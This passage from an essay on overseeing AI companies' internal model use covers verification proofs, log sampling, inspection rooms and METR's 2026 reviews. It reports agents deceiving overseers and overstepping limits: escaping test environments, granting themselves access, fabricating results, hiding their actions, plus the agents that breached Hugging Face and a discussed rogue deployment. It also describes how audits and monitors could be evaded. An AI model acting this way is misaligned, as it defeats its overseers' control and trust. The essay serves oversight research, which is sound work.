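One answer is for the company to serve the integer version to everybody. Solberg found that using it lowered two Qwen3 models' scores by less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but the company would have to accept that loss for all its users. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves that the ordinary model's computation stayed within an allowed rounding error, and checks only a random sample of its steps. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, and tightening the limit to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples. The preprint has a single author, and its proofs of complete replies cover only small models.

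A near-copy is probably good enough for testing dangerous abilities, since slightly different rounding won't remove a model's ability to help design a weapon. It's much less satisfactory for showing which model wrote a particular reply.

### Computing on secrets that neither side reveals

Secure multi-party computation would hide the auditor's questions as well as the weights. Each party splits its secret into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to the other party. If both keep only the last two digits of any sum, the company might split a weight of 7 into 52 and 55, since 52 + 55 = 107, which becomes 07. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the weight.

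Adding two secrets is easy, because each party adds the pieces it holds. Multiplying them is expensive. If the weight is w₁ + w₂ and the auditor's input is x₁ + x₂, the product is

w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂.

The company holds w₁ and x₁, and the auditor holds w₂ and x₂. Each can calculate one of these terms alone, but the middle two combine numbers from both parties, so the parties have to exchange messages. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Software can group these multiplications, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still identifies communication between the parties as a large part of the overhead.

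The simpler versions also assume that everyone follows the rules, which an auditor can't rely on. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training a small image model with protection against cheating could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic, which would cost $450,000 in network fees alone. That estimate is rough, and testing a model takes far less traffic than training one, but no demonstration here comes near frontier scale.

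### Re-running a random sample

A method that needs much less computation is to keep a log of the model's replies and re-run some of them. Suppose a company says that all of its logged outputs came from one model, but 1% came from another. The chance that 300 random entries are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An auditor who re-runs 300 random entries therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one from the other model, whether the log holds a million entries or a billion.

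The chance of catching a substitution falls quickly as it becomes rarer. If the other model wrote 0.1% of the outputs, an overseer who checked 300 samples would catch it only 26% of the time, and would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. This matters for internal use, where a company might run a secret model on a few important research jobs among millions of routine requests. Weighting the sample by the computing time each job used would make those jobs much more likely to be checked.

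Song points out that the methods that compare outputs or activations need the weights, the full prompt and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). An outside overseer normally has none of these, so it can't re-run the sample itself. The company could do so under supervision or in an enclave, or produce zero-knowledge proofs for only the sampled entries. It would have to commit to the log before the overseer draws the sample, because otherwise it could alter the entries it knew would be checked.

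Re-running the same model on the same prompt may give a different answer even if no one has cheated. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server groups requests differently over time, which can change the order of its sums and so the tokens the model produces. One different token early in a reply can change everything after it.

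Such mismatches can make replaced outputs hard to detect. If 2% of honest replies fail to reproduce, an overseer who re-runs 300 will see about six mismatches when nothing is wrong, and about nine if the company replaced 1% of its outputs. A sample of 300 is too small to tell these cases apart confidently.

Researchers have made re-running more reliable in two ways. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) fixes the random seed and measures how far each token departs from the choice of a trusted copy of the model, instead of requiring an exact match. Song reports that this method distinguishes a model from a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly. *CoRun* (2026) removes the noise by making the computation independent of other requests on the server. In a test of 32 prompts on each of three models, every reply was the same whether the prompts ran alone or in a group. But the replies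 were at most eight tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about long sessions.

Small software differences can also spoil a comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some versions of Ollama, a program for running models, skip the random draw when only one token is possible, while other programs make it anyway. The programs then use different random numbers, so their replies diverge even though the model is the same.

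### What a valid proof leaves out

All these methods support statements about a committed model or a logged reply. According to South and colleagues, a proof made after the event shows that the company has a model with this fingerprint that can produce this output from this input, but not that the company used that model at the time. They argue that enough random challenges on live replies would make it hard for a company to keep substituting another model. That works when the person checking receives the replies, as a customer does, but an overseer sees a company's internal replies only if the company hands them over.

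A proof, like an attestation, gives evidence about only one model. If a company proves model A's test answers but runs its research agents on an unlogged model B, the proofs stay valid and an overseer who samples the log at random finds nothing wrong. To rule out a model B, the overseer would need evidence from outside the log, such as records of how the company used its chips.

The proofs also don't reveal what the company uses a model for. A company could prove that model A wrote a piece of code while keeping both the prompt and the code secret. Even if the overseer saw both, a request to speed up a function looks much the same whether the function belongs to a customer's website or to the program that trains the next model.

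Commitments could still help an overseer keep track of models. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. At that speed, a company could publish a dated commitment to every checkpoint its staff start using, revealing only when each one appeared. After an incident, it could prove which checkpoint gave a particular answer. But the list would include only the checkpoints that the company chose to commit to.

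## Supervised inspection rooms: the New York Times lawsuit and the Huawei centre

An overseer who uses an API, an enclave or a proof has to know in advance what to test, so finding out what a company has in its files means reading them. In a supervised inspection room, the company loads secret material onto a computer in a guarded room, and approved visitors can read and search it but can't take copies away. Two such rooms have left a detailed public record. In San Francisco, lawyers and experts for The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data. In Banbury, Oxfordshire, security experts spent about a decade examining the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

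### Protective orders and "attorneys' eyes only"

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a company may have to show its secrets to a competitor. To protect those secrets, judges issue protective orders, which set out who may see confidential material and what they may use it for. Under the strictest label in common use, "attorneys' eyes only", the opponent's lawyers and approved outside experts can normally read a document, but the opponent's own staff can't. A lawyer for The Times could search OpenAI's training data, for example, but couldn't tell the paper's managers what was in it.

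A protective order is stronger than the confidentiality agreement an auditor usually signs because the judge overseeing the case can directly punish a lawyer who breaks it. To enforce a confidentiality agreement, the company has to sue the auditor and prove its case.

### The room in San Francisco

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for allegedly copying millions of its articles, and asked OpenAI for records of how it had used them in training. According to a court filing by The Times and other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data themselves on OpenAI's laptops. The court ordered OpenAI to set it up.

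The two sides then negotiated the rules, which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved that October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024):

- Inspectors could work from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days, with five days' notice. Each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, show photo ID and sign a log on entering and leaving.
- They used a laptop connected to the computer that held the data and to no unauthorised devices. With notice, they could leave searches running overnight.
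- They could add their own software if they delivered it seven days ahead and OpenAI approved it. OpenAI couldn't refuse unreasonably.
- They couldn't bring in phones, cameras or drives.
- They could take notes on a separate computer and record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but couldn't copy any training data into the notes. At the end of the day, they could take the notes away under supervision.
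- OpenAI could watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying, and had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.

Inspectors who needed an excerpt for a court filing saved it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then had seven business days to hand it over or object, and after an objection the two sides had three more business days to meet. An inspector could therefore wait two weeks before asking the judge to decide. Microsoft's training data came under similar rules the next spring, and the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) also provides for a secured laptop in a secure room.

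The rules protected the inspectors' privacy less well than an enclave would have. OpenAI had promised to watch only for copying, but the searches ran on its machines and the inspectors couldn't encrypt their notes, so they had to rely on OpenAI to follow the rules.

### The erased search results

On 2 November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court that they had suffered nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week using the room. They also said that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had supplied and had shut down searches that were still running.

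On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one) that OpenAI had set aside for them. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the plaintiffs described this in a letter to Judge Wang and said they had no reason to believe it was deliberate. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the file names and folders. According to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, the plaintiffs said that without these they couldn't tell where OpenAI had used their articles, and that they had to redo the work from scratch. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports that the plaintiffs lost a week's worth of search results.

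OpenAI disputed this account. Mealey's' *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reported that the two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or only reformatted it in a way that would let the plaintiffs rerun their searches. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on this. The plaintiffs instead asked OpenAI to search its own data, and spent another three months negotiating which searches it would run. OpenAI handed over the results nine months after telling the court that it couldn't do such searches efficiently.

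In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI, claiming that it had already searched its data for their articles before it proposed the room. They want it to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent there. OpenAI had said earlier that the tool the plaintiffs identified didn't do what they were asking for. The motion presents only the plaintiffs' case, and the public version omits most of the testimony it relies on. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang had postponed deciding an earlier request for sanctions but ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of its models' outputs.

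If the plaintiffs are right, the room was largely a waste of money, because OpenAI could have answered the question from its own records. Before agreeing to run its own searches, an overseer should therefore ask the company which searches it has already run.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier to British phone networks in the 2000s, and the government worried that its equipment might threaten national security. In 2010 the two sides agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened that November. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's first duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance required of members of the intelligence services. The managing director had spent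 40 years at GCHQ before he joined Huawei.

The centre's staff were Huawei employees whom the British state had vetted. Because Huawei was showing its code to its own employees, the centre is an imperfect precedent for outside auditors, and its independence is open to question. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the government created an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the phone companies. The board tried to reach decisions by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year the board paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering, and they found no major concerns.

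The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018, and it evaluated 39 products that year. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) says the staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. Many were basic faults, such as default passwords. The government's technical experts didn't think Chinese state interference had caused them.

### Matching the inspected code to the running code

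Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a process called a build turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The Banbury centre received source code, while the phone companies received binaries. If Huawei had built those binaries from different code, reviewers could have learned little about British networks by reading the source.

Reviewers can check whether the source matches the binary in use by rebuilding it and comparing the result with that binary. The two should be the same except for harmless differences, a standard the board calls "binary equivalence". Reviewers need the same tools and settings as the original programmers, and the build has to give consistent results.

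The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. But two problems had already come to light, and the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lowered this to "only limited assurance". First, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code for its products. Huawei delivered everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one, so some earlier reviews had covered incomplete code. Second, Huawei couldn't reliably build the same binary twice.

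Huawei and the centre worked on four products to fix the second problem. By 2018 they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British phone company could use that version because it depended on components the companies didn't have. The centre also looked into why the builds were inconsistent, and found that Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, that some tools gave different results each time, and that the centre couldn't easily recreate the machines. In 2019 the board said it couldn't be confident that the code the centre had inspected was exactly the code used in British networks.

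The board wanted Huawei to rebuild its process from scratch rather than repair one product at a time, so that every product in Britain would have a repeatable build and the centre would routinely compare its own binary with the one in the network. Huawei announced a $2 billion, five-year plan to improve its software engineering, which the board described as no more than an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) still offered only limited assurance. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that progress on binary equivalence during 2020 had met expectations, but that the quality of Huawei's software had not improved overall.

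The Strategist's *Huawei lessons from the United Kingdom*, an Australian commentary on the oversight board's first four reports, observed that the more the centre learned, the less confident the board became. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) pointed instead to the board's statement that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. The government's experts saw the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. I think they were largely right about the inspection, because it found the faults. But it took years and couldn't make Huawei fix them.

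The same matching problem arises with AI models. An inspector can solve it for the weights by comparing fingerprints, but linking a model to its training data is much harder. Repeating a frontier training run would be far too expensive and would probably produce different weights. The Times's experts therefore had to trust that the data in the room was the data OpenAI had trained on.

### What rooms do well and badly

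The main advantage of a room is that inspectors don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. In Banbury, they could trace a failed build back to a badly kept machine, and then to the way Huawei managed its software. An enclave that runs only code both sides have approved would make this kind of work very slow.

Inspection rooms also prevent bulk copying, because nobody can carry out terabytes of weights or training data in typed notes. Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code. But inspectors can remember small secrets, such as a model's architecture, so the AI company has to rely on vetting and legal penalties to protect them.

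Inspection rooms are slow. The Huawei centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, and its 38 staff completed about one evaluation per person in 2018. An AI company may change its internal models every few days, so an inspector could finish reviewing a model long after the company's staff had stopped using it.

The host also controls the equipment. OpenAI's engineers were able to erase a week of work by mistake because they ran the machine that held it. In Banbury, the auditors found that Huawei had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks to answer four requests for hardware. An overseer can reduce the risk of losing work by backing up its notes and results itself, or by bringing a machine that the company's engineers can't reset.

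The most serious weakness is that inspectors see only what the host puts in the room. Huawei's incomplete deliveries went uncorrected until late 2017, even though the centre had opened seven years earlier and its staff were vetted experts.

### What an overseer would need in the room

The Times inspected training data, and the Huawei centre inspected products. Neither kind of inspection would show an overseer much about how an AI company uses its own models. To learn that, the overseer would need different material from the company for each of the six internal-use questions, and something to check it against.

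| Question | What the company puts in the room | What the overseer checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Which models run inside? | a dated list of every checkpoint that staff or agents can use | records of which programs used the company's chips |
| What can they do, and what do they tend to do? | all internal test results, including abandoned tests | a few tests that the overseer runs itself |
| What tasks and permissions do they have? | each agent's instructions, tools and access rights, with past changes | access logs from the systems that the agents can reach |
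| How much research do they carry out? | records of who or what launched each experiment and wrote each code change | interviews with researchers |
| Have they misbehaved, and would anyone have caught it? | incident reports, monitoring alerts and full agent transcripts, including the chain of thought | transcripts that the overseer picks at random |
| Is the examined model the one in use? | fingerprints of the weights | a fingerprint taken from a live server that the overseer chooses |

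The third column matters most, because a company that leaves a model off the list would probably leave out that model's transcripts too. Records that other teams keep for other reasons, such as managing chips or controlling access to code, are harder to edit consistently.

The transcripts are the most useful material and probably the hardest to share. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators read agents' logs on site, but the Times case shows how removing sensitive information can spoil such records. In December 2025, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to protect users' privacy. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and, according to the plaintiffs, called the result "unusable". Transcripts of internal work contain less of the public's private information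 but more trade secrets. Because an inspection room already stops inspectors from copying the transcripts, the company has less reason to redact them.

The company also has to keep the logs long enough for someone to read them. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but the plaintiffs say billions had already been deleted by then. An overseer who asks for transcripts only after an incident may also find that they no longer exist, so before inspections start, the company needs to agree on how long it will keep them.

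Both hosts also had strong reasons to allow inspections. OpenAI was a defendant answerable to a judge, and Huawei wanted to keep selling to British phone companies. An AI company that uses a model only internally has no customers for that model who could insist on an inspection. Unless a law or court order requires one, the company can decide what goes into the room or refuse to provide a room.

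## Testing unreleased models and reading internal documents: METR's 2026 reviews

A judge backed the Times's search of OpenAI's data, and the British government backed the Huawei centre. METR has no such backing, but in early 2026 four of the largest AI companies let it test their unreleased models and answered its questions about how they used them. Anthropic later gave it far more access.

These projects relied on confidential document review. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company sends it unpublished material, such as the uncut version of a safety report, staff surveys or answers to a questionnaire. The evaluator asks follow-up questions, writes up its conclusions and shows the company the text before publishing. This is cheap to set up because it doesn't require a guarded room or an enclave. But only the contract and the evaluator's security protect the secrets,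 and the company chooses what to send.

### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed the companies rather than any particular model, so it did not have to wait for a product launch. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI development was progressing.

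METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. All four got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. These terms were better for METR than those of its GPT-5.6 Sol test in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the post.

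The companies still had a good deal of control. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without a note. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew.

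METR says the reason for these terms is that it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

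### What the pilot found

METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, asking what harmful actions agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but didn't have the means to make it highly robust, so the deployment probably wouldn't have survived a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

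According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's evidence included 44 documented cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra access rights, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many sessions the companies ran and how closely they monitored them. A company that monitors its agents carefully will also have more incidents to report than one that doesn't.

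METR also surveyed 349 people between February and April. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, describes them as technical researchers, engineers and managers, not specifically as employees of the four companies. METR's *Featured Research* gives a median self-reported change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work because of AI tools, though METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The survey is some evidence of what technical workers believe about AI, but it doesn't measure how much research AI does inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

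### Reading Anthropic's case for itself

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to redact. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.

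In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company or its customers in a way that led to disaster. METR had the five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment tests (METR 2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would weaken the results. METR also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more.

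### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published in May, covered automated research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer provide much evidence of what it couldn't do. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

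The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the survey participants believed it could. It gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, neither of which the public saw. METR found several faults in the survey.

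The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 45% or 1%. A company needs to distinguish between those estimates before it can call a risk very low. The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Staff could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

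Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the others in the same way, so it could catch answers that overstated the model's abilities but not answers that understated them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

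One of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the original version of its review, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so it also published an updated review without the complaint, but it advised readers to use the original. The mistake was small, but an outsider couldn't have found it from the published summary alone.

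METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also disputes the reasoning that Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic treated the model's inability to fully automate AI research as sufficient reason to consider the risk low. But if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate fields such as dangerous biology either. METR thought this was probably right but noted that Anthropic hadn't argued for it.

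### Outside evidence and unreleased models

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but insufficient, so it also relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

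This is a serious problem for overseeing internal use. If a company never releases a model, a reviewer can't be reassured by months of public use, and would have only the company's evidence and whatever tests the company allowed. In the March review too, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

METR's review took about two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. Its conclusion doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

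### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal a speed-up earlier than surveys do, such as trends in the efficiency of its algorithms and its research spending. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

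The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

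Anthropic invited METR to examine the question, and between mid-August and late October gave it:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- records of algorithmic efficiency and of the computing power used in training;
- headcount figures, and estimates of which staff had contributed to progress;
- staff surveys by team, and counts of code changes;
- spending on running AI agents over time;
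- documents about research that AI had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

The list comes from METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted the detailed version and withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The agreed scope of the interviews also excluded certain topics.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single number for each model. Anthropic adapted it from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that index scores rose 1.9 times as steeply after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling has a wider range.

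Unreleased models made an important difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that someone with only the public models could still claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that claim much harder to defend.

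METR looked for other explanations for the speed-up, since a steeper line doesn't show that AI caused it. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute wasn't responsible. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

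Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these reports hard to interpret. In the May review, it had already doubted that people can judge how much AI speeds up their work, based on its own randomised trials with software developers.

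A twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a doubling for the company. Suppose that people's own work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and that waiting for training runs and experiments takes up the other 45%. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about 0.5, and progress doubles. (The 55% is invented, to show how the two figures can fit together.)

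Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people rather than by working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, that might stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, and found no strong evidence of any. It wasn't confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer with access to fewer documents might well have settled on one of METR's earlier views.

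METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement in the same month that it planned to hold its initial public offering. That suggests METR has some real independence, although investors may not see faster progress as bad news.

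### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely state its general conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

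The table compares the four projects METR published in 2026 for which it set out these terms.

| Project | What METR worked from | What a company could withhold | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | models and answers from four companies | its own non-public information; it could also leave silently | some supporting details |
| Automated research, May | a non-public supplement, survey questions and answers to METR's questions | anything, including the whole review | nothing |
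| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | anything, including the whole review | nothing |
| Automated research, November | the private Risk Report, internal data and interviews | any non-public information | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR deliberately kept its October project light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report, without the deeper access that Anthropic had since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR had also seen much less that was worth redacting. The project in which METR learned the most had the heaviest redactions.

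ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

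His second reason is stronger, but it is a reason not to publish the evidence, and a much weaker reason not to show it to a regulator or a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms. thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena the full report.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to weigh it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers can't test other interpretations themselves. Several weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to trust opaque judgement. She pointed out that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods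 for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control.

### How far METR could check the answers

The companies told METR about several internal models that the public didn't know existed. Neither project's published terms gave METR a way to search for models that a company had left out.

In the pilot, METR checked for itself what the models can do by running its own tests on internal models and reading their raw reasoning. It had less control over the evidence on what the models tend to do, because the most revealing cases happen during ordinary work, and a company has to notice them before it can report them. METR therefore also used the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. This was better evidence of whether a company would catch misbehaviour than a questionnaire, since most companies would presumably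 say their monitoring is adequate.

The pilot also covered how staff used agents and what safeguards limited the agents. A written answer describes the permissions agents are supposed to have, so an evaluator would need to check the access settings or try a forbidden action from inside to find out whether those are the permissions in place.

METR's most thorough evidence was on how much research AI does, and it checked that evidence mainly by comparing separate records. For instance, if Anthropic had understated the role of AI in its surveys, the results might not have matched its spending on agents, counts of code changes and benchmark scores. Faking one of these figures is easy, but faking all of them consistently would take a lot of planning. However, all the figures came from Anthropic. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis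 and gave feedback. They probably understood the subject better than anyone else at the company, but relying on them made METR's review less independent.

Neither project gave METR a way to keep checking that the models it had examined were still the ones in use. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 after 15 July, the cut-off for its August Risk Report. METR's review of that report came out on 5 November, almost four months after the cut-off.

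## Six days on site: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's reviews depended on the companies to notice and report their agents' misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices and read the raw records of one serious incident.

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had tried to cut the AI agents off from the internet and from each other. But according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents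 on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and why, and to look for the root cause, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

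OpenAI agreed to a narrower one the next day. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they could answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
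2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in METR's proposal, but OpenAI's agreement left out much of the rest.

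| Topic in METR's proposal | Could the investigators examine it? |
|---|---|
| Models, instructions and events | yes, from 26 June to 13 July |
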